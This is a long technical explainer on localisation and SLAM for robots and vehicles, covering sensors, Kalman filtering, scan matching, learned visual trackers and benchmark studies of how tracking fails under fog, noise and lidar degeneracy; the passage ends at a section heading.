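# Localisation and mapping when sensors fail or are deceived

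## How robots and vehicles estimate their position

Localisation means estimating a vehicle's pose, which is its position and orientation, from sensor measurements. Delivery robots, self-driving cars, aircraft and ships all do this many times a second, and their software uses the result to plan routes and steer. Odometry is a step-by-step form of localisation that estimates the vehicle's motion since its last pose and adds it to that pose. The errors from each step accumulate, and the accumulated error is called drift. Where no map exists, a vehicle can build one as it travels and locate itself within it, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. *SLAM Handbook*, by Carlone, Kim and colleagues, traces the term to Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard in 1995.

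In an experiment, researchers can check a position estimate afterwards against a more accurate instrument, but a vehicle on the road has no such reference. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system in operation has only its estimate and a computed uncertainty, which can also be wrong. Most of the difficulty in coping with failed or deceived sensors comes from this.

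### What the sensors measure

Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, divide positioning sensors into relative and absolute ones. Cameras, lidars, inertial units and wheel sensors give accurate, frequent measurements relative to the surroundings or the starting point, but position estimates based only on them drift. Satellite positioning gives an absolute position on the Earth, and its accuracy depends on where the receiver is. With a detailed map, a camera or lidar can also give an absolute position by matching what is around the vehicle to objects at known coordinates.

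A GNSS receiver, which uses systems such as GPS and Galileo, finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites in known orbits. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) puts the accuracy of GPS at 1 to 5 metres under open sky. Tunnels and tall buildings block the signals. A signal that bounces off a façade arrives late, so the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite. Averaging does little to reduce this error, known as multipath error, while a car is stationary beside the same building.

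Lidar sends out laser pulses and returns a cloud of points at measured distances. To estimate position, an algorithm compares the cloud with an earlier one or with a map. The comparison needs distinctive shapes, so it can fail in a long smooth tunnel, which has the same shape along its whole length. Fog, dust and heavy rain also remove points or add false ones.

Each pixel of a camera image gives a direction but no distance. A system can work out distance by viewing the same point from two places, either through two lenses a known distance apart or through one lens that moves. Darkness, glare, motion blur and blank walls leave few points to track. With a single moving camera, the images alone also do not determine scale, because a model village filmed from a toy car can look identical to a real village filmed from a real car.

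An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, which makes it hard to block. The system integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a small constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An uncorrected bias of 0.01 metres per second squared produces half a metre of error after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Wheel sensors count rotations, so their distance estimate is wrong when a tyre slips or its real radius differs from the assumed one. Heading errors matter too, because a car that continues by dead reckoning (measured motion alone) with a heading error of one degree is 0.35 metres off to the side after 20 metres.

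The case for combining sensors is that their weaknesses differ. Reid and colleagues describe a Ford research car that carried lidar, radar, cameras, a GNSS receiver and an inertial unit. They judged in 2019 that no single technology met the needs of automated driving in all weather, road and traffic conditions.

### The predict-and-correct cycle

The Kalman filter is the standard tool for combining measurements. It stores an estimate and its variance, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. It repeatedly predicts the new state from the measured motion, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The variances of the prediction and the measurement determine the size of the correction.

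Take a car on a straight road, so that position is one number. Wheel sensors and the last estimate predict that the car is at 10.0 metres, with a variance of 0.04 square metres (a typical error of 0.2 metres). A second sensor then measures 10.3 metres, with a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 metres). The share of the disagreement that the filter adopts is the Kalman gain:

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + measurement variance) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

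The innovation is the measurement minus its predicted value, here 0.3 metres. The corrected estimate is 10.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 10.24 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 0.04 = 0.008, a typical error of about 0.09 metres, which is smaller than that of either source alone. If the next stretch of driving adds 0.032 of variance, the prediction's variance returns to 0.04 and the cycle repeats with the same gain. Real filters follow the same logic, but they track position, velocity, orientation and sensor biases together, use matrices in place of single numbers, and approximate curved motion with straight pieces.

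The filter also detects problems mainly through the innovation. If both variances are right, innovations should scatter around zero with a variance of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. A gate is a threshold on the size of the innovation. Set at three standard deviations, or 0.67 metres, it rejects about three good measurements in a thousand when the noise is Gaussian. A reading of 12 metres has an innovation of 2 metres, so the filter discards it. With several measurements at once, the filter squares the innovation, scales it by its expected covariance and compares the result with a chi-squared threshold. Yan and colleagues describe such tests as the usual check when the true state is unavailable.

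The gate can accept bad measurements and reject good ones. Suppose the car is at 10.0 metres and a faulty sensor reports 10.6. The innovation is 0.6 metres, which passes the gate, and the estimate moves 0.48 metres in the wrong direction. The gate also tests each measurement against the prediction, not the true position, so a filter whose prediction is wrong can reject the only sensor that is right. The gate also widens when measurements stop. After ten steps of prediction alone, the variance has grown from 0.008 to 0.328, the gate accepts innovations of up to 1.74 metres, and the gain is 0.97. The first reading after a tunnel therefore gets nearly all the weight when the gate is least able to screen it.

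### Noise, faults, loss and deception

Noise is the random error that the filter's variances already describe. In the example, a measurement that is 0.1 metres off is noise, which the correction step is designed to handle. A fault is an error that the variances don't describe, such as one caused by a reflected satellite signal, a slipping wheel or a deliberately false reading. The term covers both accidental and deliberate errors because the filter's arithmetic is the same for both.

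When a sensor stops providing measurements, the filter keeps predicting and its estimated uncertainty grows, as it should. Jamming causes this deliberately by drowning out the signal until the sensor returns nothing usable. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the sensor accepts as real. The false measurements arrive on time with the usual small variance, so the estimated uncertainty can stay at centimetres while the true error grows to metres.

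### Scan matching

Scan matching turns a lidar cloud into a pose measurement. The algorithm starts from a guess of the vehicle's motion, often the filter's prediction, and moves the new cloud accordingly. It pairs each point with the nearest point or surface in a reference cloud and computes the distance between them, called the residual. It then calculates how a small shift or turn would change each residual and solves for the adjustment that most reduces the sum of the squared residuals. It applies this adjustment and pairs the points again, repeating the process until the adjustments become negligible. A poor first guess can lead to wrong pairs and a wrong pose with low estimated uncertainty.

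*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) gives the algebra. For each point i, Jᵢ is the derivative of the point's residual with respect to the pose. The sum of JᵢᵀJᵢ over all points is a matrix H, which must be inverted to compute the adjustment. H measures how firmly the scan fixes the pose in each direction. In a straight corridor, a sideways shift changes the distance to both walls, so the eigenvalue of H for that direction is large. A shift along the corridor changes almost nothing, so the corresponding eigenvalue is close to zero and its inverse is enormous. Tiny noise in the points then produces a large, meaningless adjustment. In this state, called degeneracy, the measurements do not determine the pose in some direction, however many points they contain.

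A vehicle can match each scan to its own recent scans, but the resulting odometry drifts. Matching scans to a map surveyed beforehand gives an absolute position, as long as the street still resembles the map.

### Factor graphs and loop closure

A factor graph lets later measurements correct earlier estimates, which a basic Kalman filter cannot do because it keeps only the current state. The graph's nodes are the unknowns, which are the vehicle's poses at successive moments and, often, the positions of landmarks. Each measurement is a factor that links the nodes it concerns, with a residual and a weight. "The robot moved 10 metres between pose 3 and pose 4" is one factor, and a satellite fix on pose 4 is another. The solution is the set of values for the unknowns that minimises the weighted sum of squared residuals. With Gaussian noise, this is also the most probable set. *Deep Patch Visual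 Odometry* (Teed, Lipson and Deng, 2022) notes that modern visual odometry almost universally works this way. *Factor Graphs for Robot Perception* (Dellaert and Kaess, 2017) explains that the computation comes down to repeatedly solving large sparse linear systems. They are sparse because each measurement involves only a few of the unknowns.

Loop closure uses the graph to remove drift. The system looks for a stored image or scan that resembles the current view and checks that the two fit together geometrically. It then computes the relative pose between them, adds it to the graph as a new factor, and solves the whole graph again.

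Suppose a robot drives 20 metres out and 20 metres back in four legs, and its odometry reads +10.2, +10.2, −9.8 and −9.8 metres. These readings put its final position 0.8 metres from the start, but a loop closure places it exactly at the start. If the four odometry readings and the loop closure have equal weight, least squares lowers each signed reading by 0.16 metres, to +10.04, +10.04, −9.96 and −9.96, which leaves the final position 0.16 metres from the start. If the loop closure has a much higher weight, each reading falls by almost exactly 0.2 metres, so the outward legs shorten to 10 metres, the return legs lengthen to 10 metres, and the path closes. A correct match therefore corrects every pose on the route, but a false match, such as one between two corridors that look alike, would distort every pose in the same way.

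### What "learned" means

In a classical camera system, hand-written rules find the points to track. ORB-SLAM2, a common baseline, detects corner-like keypoints, computes a short description of each and matches them between images. It then adjusts the camera poses and three-dimensional points together to minimise the reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where a point should appear and where it does. This process, called bundle adjustment, is a factor-graph problem with cameras and points as its nodes. Neural networks have replaced parts of this pipeline, and how a system fails depends a good deal on which parts they replace.

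The smallest change is to use a network trained on many images to find or match the feature points, and keep the classical geometry for the later steps. The system can count the remaining matches and report that tracking has failed if there are too few.

In a second family of methods, a network learns to match images and an optimiser computes the poses. *DROID-SLAM* (Teed and Deng, 2021) is the best-known example. Its network compares two images and outputs a correction to the current match and a confidence weight for every position on a grid. A bundle-adjustment layer then solves for the camera poses and depths that best fit the corrected matches, and the next round of matching starts from the improved poses. Training runs through this layer, so the network learns matches that lead to good poses. Although trained only on synthetic video, the system tracked 30 of the 32 sequences in ETH-3D,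 a real depth-camera benchmark, while the next best system tracked 19.

Teed and colleagues later developed a sparser version of the method, Deep Patch Visual Odometry (DPVO), which tracks a small number of image patches. Randomly chosen patches worked well. On the same graphics card, DPVO averaged 60 frames a second and used 4.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 frames a second and 8.7 gigabytes for DROID-SLAM without its global optimisation. DPVO performs only odometry. It discards old frames as it runs and cannot recognise a place it has left. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (2024) adds two loop-closure mechanisms to correct the drift.

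In both systems the confidence weight limits the influence of bad measurements, much as a gate does in a Kalman filter. Teed and colleagues count this as an advantage because the network rejects outliers without hand-tuned rules. But a learned weight has no false-alarm rate that can be calculated from a noise model, as a gate of three standard deviations does, and its quality depends on how closely the training images resemble those the system encounters in use. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found that on degraded images ORB-SLAM2 often stops returning a path, while DPVO and DROID-SLAM keep returning one that drifts.

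The third family uses networks that output geometry directly. DUSt3R takes two images from cameras of unknown focal length and returns a three-dimensional point for every pixel of both, in one coordinate frame. Its successor, MASt3R, adds features for matching. *MASt3R-SLAM* (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2024) builds on this to run in real time at 15 frames a second. The system passes each new image through the network with the latest keyframe (a stored reference image), matches their pixels and solves for the relative pose. It merges the new points into the keyframe's, looks for loop closures among older keyframes and optimises the whole graph. Murai and colleagues found that the predicted depths were often inconsistent and that the scale changed from one prediction to the next. Their tracker therefore relies mainly on the directions to points and gives distance only a small weight, and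 every pose in the graph has its own scale factor.

VGGT, a larger network, accepts many images at once and returns depths and camera poses together, but a 24-gigabyte graphics card has enough memory for only about 60 images. *VGGT-SLAM* (Maggio, Lim and Carlone, 2025) cut a long video into submaps that share an image and joined them in a factor graph with loop closures. With uncalibrated cameras, two submaps can differ by stretch, shear and perspective as well as by position and scale, so this first version estimated 15 numbers for every join. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) reports that this freedom let the map warp quickly between loop closures, and that the joins became degenerate when the camera faced only a flat wall or floor. The new version requires the shared image to have the same position, rotation and calibration in both submaps, and solves separately for scale. Its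 pose error on a standard indoor benchmark was about 23 percent lower, but it still does not recover the true size of the scene.

Some newer systems move more of the pipeline into the network. *World SLAM Model* (2026) lists SLAM-Former, which puts tracking, mapping and global refinement into a single transformer. Others limit the network's role. *Stereo Visual Odometry with In-the-Loop Geometric Feed-Forward Models Towards Dense Metric Mapping* (2026) describes ScaRF-SLAM, which tracks with ordinary features and uses the network only for the dense map, so the network's errors don't affect the pose. This separation is appealing for a vehicle that has to detect its own failures, but it also means the dense map does not improve the tracking.

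### How researchers score a trajectory

Two measures dominate the published results. Absolute trajectory error compares whole paths. The evaluator first aligns the estimated path with the true one, then takes the distance between the two at each of N moments and computes the root mean square:

absolute trajectory error = √( (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − S(p̂ᵢ)‖² )

Here pᵢ is the true position, p̂ᵢ the estimated one and S the alignment. Relative error instead measures the difference between the true and estimated movement over a fixed interval, such as one second or ten metres. A single badly estimated turn early on increases the absolute error of everything after it but affects the relative error only around the turn.

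Alignment is necessary because a SLAM system starts its map at an arbitrary origin, but it also removes real errors from the score. An estimate that places a car exactly one metre too far left for the whole drive scores zero error. For a single camera, the alignment usually fits scale as well as rotation and translation because, as Teed and Deng note, such a camera recovers its path only up to a similarity transform. A system that reports a 100-metre drive as 50 metres, with every bend in proportion, then also scores zero error, although a car steering by that estimate would be 50 metres from where it should be. The fit also uses the whole path, which a vehicle doesn't have while it is still moving.

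An average error can hide short failures. If 990 poses are off by 0.1 metres and ten are off by 2 metres, the root mean square error is only 0.22 metres. A run that returns no path has no error to average, so a fragile system can look accurate if the results table omits its failed runs. Thomas and colleagues therefore record whether each run produced a usable trajectory before recording its error.

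### How much error a lane allows

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a centred car can move sideways before it touches the lane line. They subtracted the width of a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors, from the width of a US lane and halved the result, which gave 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. These figures recur in research on attacks against self-driving cars, where later papers round them to 0.74 and 0.29. They correspond to a vehicle 2.13 metres wide in lanes of 3.6 and 2.7 metres. The local figure is strict, because Reid and colleagues describe 2.7-metre lanes as the exception, typically found on quiet residential streets.

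Reid and colleagues also arrived at 0.29 metres for local roads, but they used a different method, and the agreement is partly a coincidence. They assumed wider lanes with tight curves, where a long car needs extra room, and reserved part of the margin for errors in orientation. For freeways, the same method gives 0.57 metres, well below 0.74. These figures are alert limits, the largest errors the operation can tolerate. For everyday accuracy, they require errors to stay below 0.10 metres on local roads and 0.20 metres on freeways 95 percent of the time.

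Ordinary GPS, accurate to 1 to 5 metres, is too imprecise by either set of figures to keep a car in its lane on its own. Sato's margins assume that the car starts in the exact centre of the lane and that the controller follows the estimate perfectly, so the real margin for localisation error is smaller. In the Kalman example, the faulty reading of 10.6 metres passed a three-standard-deviation gate and moved the estimate by 0.48 metres. If that position were measured across the road and the controller steered to correct the apparent offset, the car would stay in its lane on the highway but cross the line on the narrow local street.

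## How camera-based tracking fails when images degrade

Darkness, fog, blur and sensor noise leave a camera tracker with fewer points to match between images, or shift their apparent positions. A feature-based system such as ORB-SLAM2 counts its matched keypoints and stops reporting poses when too few remain. A learned tracker such as DPVO or DROID-SLAM usually keeps reporting poses, which may be wrong by tens or hundreds of metres. When a tracker stops, other software can detect this and switch to another sensor or halt the vehicle, but wrong poses produce no such signal. Deliberately altered images, covered in a later section, can also cause either failure.

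ORB-SLAM2 matches two keypoints only if they have similar descriptions and fit a common camera motion. After losing track, it searches its stored keyframes for a matching view. Thomas and colleagues point out that this search relies on the same keypoints, so the noise that broke the tracking also hinders recovery.

A learned tracker weights each match by its confidence in it, but these weights set only the match's influence relative to the others. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the solution unchanged, so the tracker still produces a pose when all the matches in an image are equally doubtful. An error of 2 centimetres per frame, always in the same direction, adds up to 90 metres over 4,500 frames.

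### Lost runs and drifting runs

Thomas and colleagues measured both failures on sequence 00 of KITTI, a standard set of recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. The sequence covers about 3.7 kilometres. They made 115 corrupted copies of its video with the same path, calibration and timing, so only the images differed.

The copies fall into three groups, each with five levels of severity. Thirteen image-space effects, including Gaussian noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, alter the picture regardless of how far away objects are. Seven geometry-aware effects, including fog, rain and low light, use depth or a physical model of the scene where this matters. The simulated fog, for example, hides a distant building but leaves the nearby kerb visible. Three compound effects combine a contrast change with rain, fog or brightness.

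ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM each used a single camera and received no extra training on corrupted images. ORB-SLAM2 returned a path that Thomas and colleagues could compare with the true one in 37 of 63 image-space runs, 15 of 23 geometry-aware runs and 10 of 15 compound runs. These counts exclude some planned runs that are missing from the archive. ORB-SLAM2 failed at every tested severity of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, but brightness changes and JPEG compression did much less harm. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path every time, but their absolute trajectory error often exceeded 100 metres under geometry-aware and compound effects.

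The corruption probably did not cause all of that error. On the eleven clean KITTI routes, the median error was already 64.9 metres for DPVO and 82.0 metres for DROID-SLAM, compared with 8.2 metres for ORB-SLAM2. These are long drives with one camera, so small errors in scale and heading grow over kilometres. Even ORB-SLAM2 returned a path with an error of 518 metres on the clean images of sequence 01. A classical system can therefore also drift without stopping, and its usual advantage is that it stops more often when the images are bad.

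The test for a usable path was also lenient enough to pass a run that tracked only part of the route, so 37 out of 63 may overstate how often ORB-SLAM2 would have been useful to a moving car.

### When the simulated weather changes the ranking

Which learned tracker is better depends on the type of corruption. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of the 43 image-space settings with results for both trackers, but DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 geometry-aware settings and in 14 of the 15 compound ones. An engineer who tested only with the image-space effects, which are easier to produce, would probably choose DPVO, whereas tests with simulated fog and rain would favour DROID-SLAM.

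Thomas and colleagues suggest that the two designs explain the difference. DROID-SLAM matches points across the whole image and readjusts all its keyframes together, so it can use the parts of the scene still visible through fog and correct some of the accumulated error. DPVO uses only sparse patches and recent frames. They did not switch these components off one at a time, so the explanation remains untested.

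They then compared the simulated conditions with real recordings from 4Seasons, a driving dataset that covers different weather and times of day. The table shows which tracker had the lower error and by how much. The simulated margins are averages over the five severity levels.

| Simulated condition | Better tracker in simulation | Real recording | Better tracker in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
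| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The ranking held for rain and winter but reversed for the evening. A uniform change in brightness does not reproduce the headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure and longer motion blur of real evenings.

Two matches out of three is weak evidence that the simulation predicts rankings, since coin tosses would do at least as well half the time. Each real condition was also recorded only once, on a different route from the simulated one, and the ranking of the two trackers changed from route to route even on clean KITTI video. The evening mismatch is more informative because it shows that the tracker that does better in a plausible simulation can do worse on a real recording.

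The severity levels are also a poor guide to difficulty. As simulated rain increased from the lightest level to the heaviest, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres, while DPVO's stayed between 125.5 and 129.2. Heavier rain changes which points remain trackable, and with a single run per setting, a different set of points can produce a better path by chance.

A comparison of clean and degraded images is fairer when the camera follows the same path in both. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *RealX3D*, did this by moving a camera along a rail, once in good conditions and again with real smoke, dim light or blur. Methods that reconstruct a scene through smoke or murky water had performed well on synthetic images but did much worse in real smoke, whose density varies across the room. Several methods designed for blurred images did no better than a standard method with no correction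 for blur.

### Searching for the failure point

In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) specify test conditions in physical units, such as metres of visibility, millimetres of rain per hour or the percentage of video frames lost. A severity of "three out of five" would mean little to someone deciding whether a vehicle can drive in today's fog. Their software applies these conditions to existing recordings. They tested seven SLAM systems on three datasets, with three systems on each.

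Their fog model shows how the units work. For visibility V, the share of light from an object at distance d that gets through the fog is

transmission = exp(−3.912 × d / V)

At the visibility distance, 2 percent of the light from an object reaches the camera directly. To add fog to an image, the software estimates the depth of every pixel, dims it accordingly and fills in the rest with the grey of the fog.

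With two cameras, ORB-SLAM3 coped well with most conditions on a 200-frame KITTI clip. Its error was 0.13 metres on the clean clip, 0.17 metres in rain of 200 millimetres per hour, and 0.36 metres in rain with motion blur. In fog at night, the error rose from 0.21 metres at 50 metres of visibility to 30 metres at 20 metres of visibility, and at 10 metres of visibility the system lost track altogether.

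Hefny and colleagues used bisection to find the visibility at which tracking failed, repeatedly halving the range that had to contain it. They defined failure as an error above 1.5 metres, started with a range of 10 to 200 metres, and stopped once the range was no wider than 5 metres. Rounding each midpoint down to a whole metre gives the following sequence, which matches the final range and number of trials they published.

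| Trial | Visibility tested | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | Fail | – |
| 2 | 200 m | Pass | 10 to 200 m |
| 3 | 105 m | Pass | 10 to 105 m |
| 4 | 57 m | Pass | 10 to 57 m |
| 5 | 33 m | Pass | 10 to 33 m |
| 6 | 21 m | Fail | 21 to 33 m |
| 7 | 27 m | Pass | 21 to 27 m |
| 8 | 24 m | Pass | 21 to 24 m |

The error rose from 0.30 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21 metres. Testing the range in small steps would have taken 37 trials. A second search, which took six trials, showed that the SLAM system Photo-SLAM could lose 45 percent of frames and keep tracking, but lost track at 47 percent.

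By the fog formula, the share of light that gets through the fog from an object 10 metres away falls from 20 percent at 24 metres of visibility to 16 percent at 21 metres. This small loss raised the error 93-fold, which suggests that the system depends on a minimum number of usable points. Good tracking in slightly thinner fog is therefore little evidence that a vehicle will track well over the next few metres.

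In fog with 20 and 21 metres of visibility, ORB-SLAM3 still returned a path, but its error was around 30 metres. It stopped returning a path only in thicker fog. So as conditions worsen, even a system that can report its own failure may drift before it does so.

The exact boundary depends on the simulation and the chosen threshold. To simulate night, Hefny and colleagues used a neural network that converts each frame separately, and they note that this can cause flicker, which may itself disturb tracking. The 1.5-metre threshold is about twice the 0.735-metre margin on a highway lane. Even the 0.30-metre error that passed would slightly exceed the 0.285-metre margin on a narrow local road if it were entirely sideways.

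Bisection also assumes that the system passes on one side of a single boundary and fails on the other. DROID-SLAM's error fell in heavier rain, which shows that this need not be true. If a system failed at 60 metres of visibility, recovered at 50 and failed again at 20, the search could find the boundary near 20 and miss the other failure. A few extra trials within the range marked as safe would help check for such failures.

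### Why the two studies disagree about classical systems

Hefny and colleagues concluded that ORB-SLAM3 was more stable outdoors than the other systems they tested, whereas Thomas and colleagues found that ORB-SLAM2 often returned nothing. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in nearly every important respect.

ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras on the KITTI clip, so it could measure distance from a single pair of images, while S3PO-GS and GigaSLAM used one camera each. In the other study, ORB-SLAM2 used only one camera and had to work out distances from its own motion before it could start tracking. The outdoor comparison did not include DPVO or DROID-SLAM, so it doesn't show whether they would have beaten ORB-SLAM3.

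The length of the recordings also matters. The 200-frame clip lasts about 20 seconds, while the full KITTI route takes more than seven minutes. On the longer drive, a system has many more chances to lose track on a bad stretch and much more time to accumulate error from drift.

The two studies also tested different corruptions. Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow account for at least half of ORB-SLAM2's 26 unusable image-space runs, and Hefny and colleagues tested none of the three. Speckled noise is especially harmful to a detector that looks for small corner-like patterns, because it creates false corners throughout the image. Hefny and colleagues did test night fog, the one condition that badly affected ORB-SLAM3, but the other study did not.

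Finally, the two teams counted failure differently. Thomas and colleagues accepted any path they could compare with the true path, even one that was 518 metres off. Under the fog search's 1.5-metre threshold, the median clean runs of ORB-SLAM2 and both learned trackers would have failed.

Real recordings support parts of both accounts. *ROVER* (2024) is a dataset recorded by a modified robotic lawn mower in gardens, a park and a campus, in different seasons and at different times of day. In its tests of SLAM systems, a run succeeds only if the estimated path covers at least 80 percent of the recording with at least one pose per second. With one of the single cameras, ORB-SLAM3 succeeded in 26 percent of runs and DPVO in all of them. ORB-SLAM3 had the lower average error, 3.60 metres against 6.47, but that average leaves out the three quarters of its runs that failed, which were probably the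 hardest. With a wide-angle fisheye camera, ORB-SLAM3's success rate rose to 95 percent, while DROID-SLAM's fell from 95 percent to 26.

A depth camera helped both systems by day but did not protect them at night:

| Condition | ORB-SLAM3: error | ORB-SLAM3: success | DROID-SLAM: error | DROID-SLAM: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.47 m | 100% | 0.32 m | 100% |
| Dusk | 6.17 m | 100% | 1.28 m | 100% |
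| Night | 8.68 m | 60% | 5.62 m | 100% |
| Night with a lamp | 4.78 m | 80% | 0.51 m | 100% |

The results at dusk resemble those in simulated fog. ORB-SLAM3 completed every run at dusk, but its average error was thirteen times higher than in daylight. It began to fail outright only after dark.

### Motion, depth and timing errors

Problems other than bad images can also disrupt camera systems. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Robust-Ego3D, a benchmark that also varies the camera's motion, its depth readings and the timing between sensors. It has 124 settings, simulated in eight scanned indoor rooms. Most of the systems tested estimate the camera's pose by rendering an image from their own map and adjusting the pose until the rendering matches the camera's view. Xu and colleagues also tested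 ORB-SLAM3 for reference.

Most of the rendering systems tolerated corrupted colour images fairly well, but ORB-SLAM3 often lost track. Corruption that varied in strength from frame to frame was harder to handle than constant corruption because it made new images look different from the map.

Missing depth readings did little harm because a system can leave those pixels out of its calculation. Noisy readings did a lot of harm because wrong values skew the pose estimate. In GO-SLAM, depth noise raised the error from 0.46 to 3.78 centimetres, making it less accurate than the version without a depth sensor. An extra sensor therefore improves an estimate only if the system can detect and ignore bad readings.

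Sudden motion also caused errors. Several of the systems begin each search by assuming that the camera will keep moving as it did in the last frame, which is nearly right on smooth recordings. Random shifts at every frame, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 centimetres along each axis, made most of the systems much less accurate. In a separate test on clean video, removing the assumption of steady motion raised the average error from 0.36 to 5.68 centimetres. Allowing 200 adjustment steps per frame instead of 40 raised it further, to 15.30 centimetres. More steps can carry the optimiser further towards a wrong solution when it starts from a bad guess.

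ORB-SLAM3 handled fast motion better than most of the rendering systems because it searches for matching keypoints and can start from a rougher guess of the camera's pose. Xu and colleagues applied the same approach in CorrGS, which matches points between the rendered and real images to get a starting pose and then refines it. On video with ten times the normal motion between frames, the longer-running version of CorrGS had an average error of 0.45 centimetres. CorrGS also makes a simple prediction of the pose from earlier motion, and rejects the match-based pose if the prediction fits the image better. Without this check, the average error rose to 11.91 centimetres, almost entirely because of one room.

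Xu and colleagues tested timing errors by delaying one sensor's images relative to the other's by up to about 20 frames. Accuracy fell as the delay grew, but the best systems degraded less than they did under sudden motion, and their ranking stayed the same. The tests used static rooms and moderate camera speeds. Delays may matter more for a car, which at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second.

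Adding another fault did not always increase the error. In one room, GO-SLAM's error was 0.51 metres with snow and motion blur, and 0.62 metres when image noise was added. Adding JPEG compression as well lowered it to 0.36 metres, perhaps because compression smooths away some of the noise. Testing each fault separately will find many weaknesses, but it cannot predict the error when several occur at once.

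### Networks that predict geometry directly

The networks that output poses and depth directly, such as VGGT and its successors, have improved quickly, and they rarely fail to return a result. *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (2025) tested DUSt3R, MASt3R and VGGT on aerial photographs that overlapped by only 10 percent. DUSt3R and MASt3R returned a pose for every photograph, with position errors of more than 100 metres and angular errors of more than 48 degrees. VGGT was more accurate, and it returned poses in cases where COLMAP, a standard classical program, returned none. Without a reference to compare against, a user could not tell from the presence of a pose whether it was accurate.

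*SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, evaluated 52 models on public datasets and on its own recordings of streets, stations and museums. On 7-Scenes, a set of short indoor videos, 14 of the models drifted by at most 18.2 percent. On the paper's own short recordings, which had a similar number of frames, the same models drifted by 42 to 221 percent. The images had no added noise or fog. The main difference was that the camera moved 0.55 metres between frames instead of 0.10, so successive images overlapped less. On walks of 250 to 300 metres, drift was roughly double that on the short recordings, even though the camera moved less between frames.

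Pi-Long reduced drift by dividing a long video into overlapping pieces, running a network on each and aligning the results. On the longest of the team's recordings, it drifted by 27 percent, while the other systems drifted by 51 to 155 percent or collapsed the path into a small area. Learned systems can also visibly lose track, as VGGT-SLAM did when it returned poses for only 10 percent of that recording's frames. None of the models estimated its own reliability, a problem discussed in a later section.

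Chen and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring a path can hide this kind of failure. The standard alignment uses least squares, so a few wildly wrong poses pull the fit towards themselves and reduce their measured error. In controlled tests, this understated the error by a factor of up to 2.6. Published errors for badly failing trackers may therefore be too low.

Real image degradation affects these networks very unevenly. Liu and colleagues scored four of them out of 100 for the accuracy of their poses, on clean images and on images with real smoke, blur, dim light and other faults:

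| Network | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 3 | 89.7 | 59.9 |
| Pi3 | 86.6 | 76.2 |
| VGGT | 86.1 | 82.7 |
| MapAnything | 61.2 | 48.5 |

Blur reduced pose accuracy most, since it affects the whole image and leaves few sharp details to match. Depth Anything 3 was the most accurate network on clean images but lost a third of its score on degraded ones, while VGGT scored slightly lower on clean images and lost only 4 percent. An engineer who chose by accuracy on clean images would therefore have picked the wrong network for a robot that has to work in smoke or poor light.

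## When laser, wheel and inertial sensors degrade or drop out

A lidar in a long, smooth corridor, unlike a camera in fog, still returns plenty of points, but they contain no information about how far along the corridor the vehicle is. Wheel sensors also keep producing readings at the normal rate when the wheels slip, as do inertial units when they are overloaded. The estimator therefore has to determine how informative each sensor is, and an error there can do as much harm as the sensor fault.

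### Why a corridor leaves one direction undetermined

In scan matching, the matrix H is the sum of JᵢᵀJᵢ over all points. Hatleskog and Alexis (2024), in *Probabilistic Degeneracy Detection for Point-to-Plane Error Minimization*, write J for a point p on a flat surface, leaving aside its weight, as

J = [ (p × n)ᵀ  nᵀ ]

Here n is the surface's normal, the unit vector perpendicular to it. The first three numbers give the effect of a small rotation on the residual, and the last three give the effect of a small shift. A shift parallel to a wall leaves the residual unchanged, so the wall adds nothing to H in that direction.

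Each eigenvalue λ of H measures the information in one direction of motion. If every distance has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the pose in that direction is σ/√λ, so a small eigenvalue means large uncertainty.

Take a corridor in which the lidar has 3 centimetres of range noise and returns 1,000 points from the side walls and 4 from the end wall. Ignoring rotation, each point adds 1 to the eigenvalue for the direction its wall faces:

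across the corridor: 3 cm / √1,000 ≈ 0.1 cm

along the corridor: 3 cm / √4 = 1.5 cm

Without the four end-wall points, the eigenvalue along the corridor is zero, so every position along it fits the scan equally well. Another 10,000 side-wall points would not help. An open field leaves both horizontal shifts and rotation about the vertical axis undetermined.

### How noise hides the weak direction

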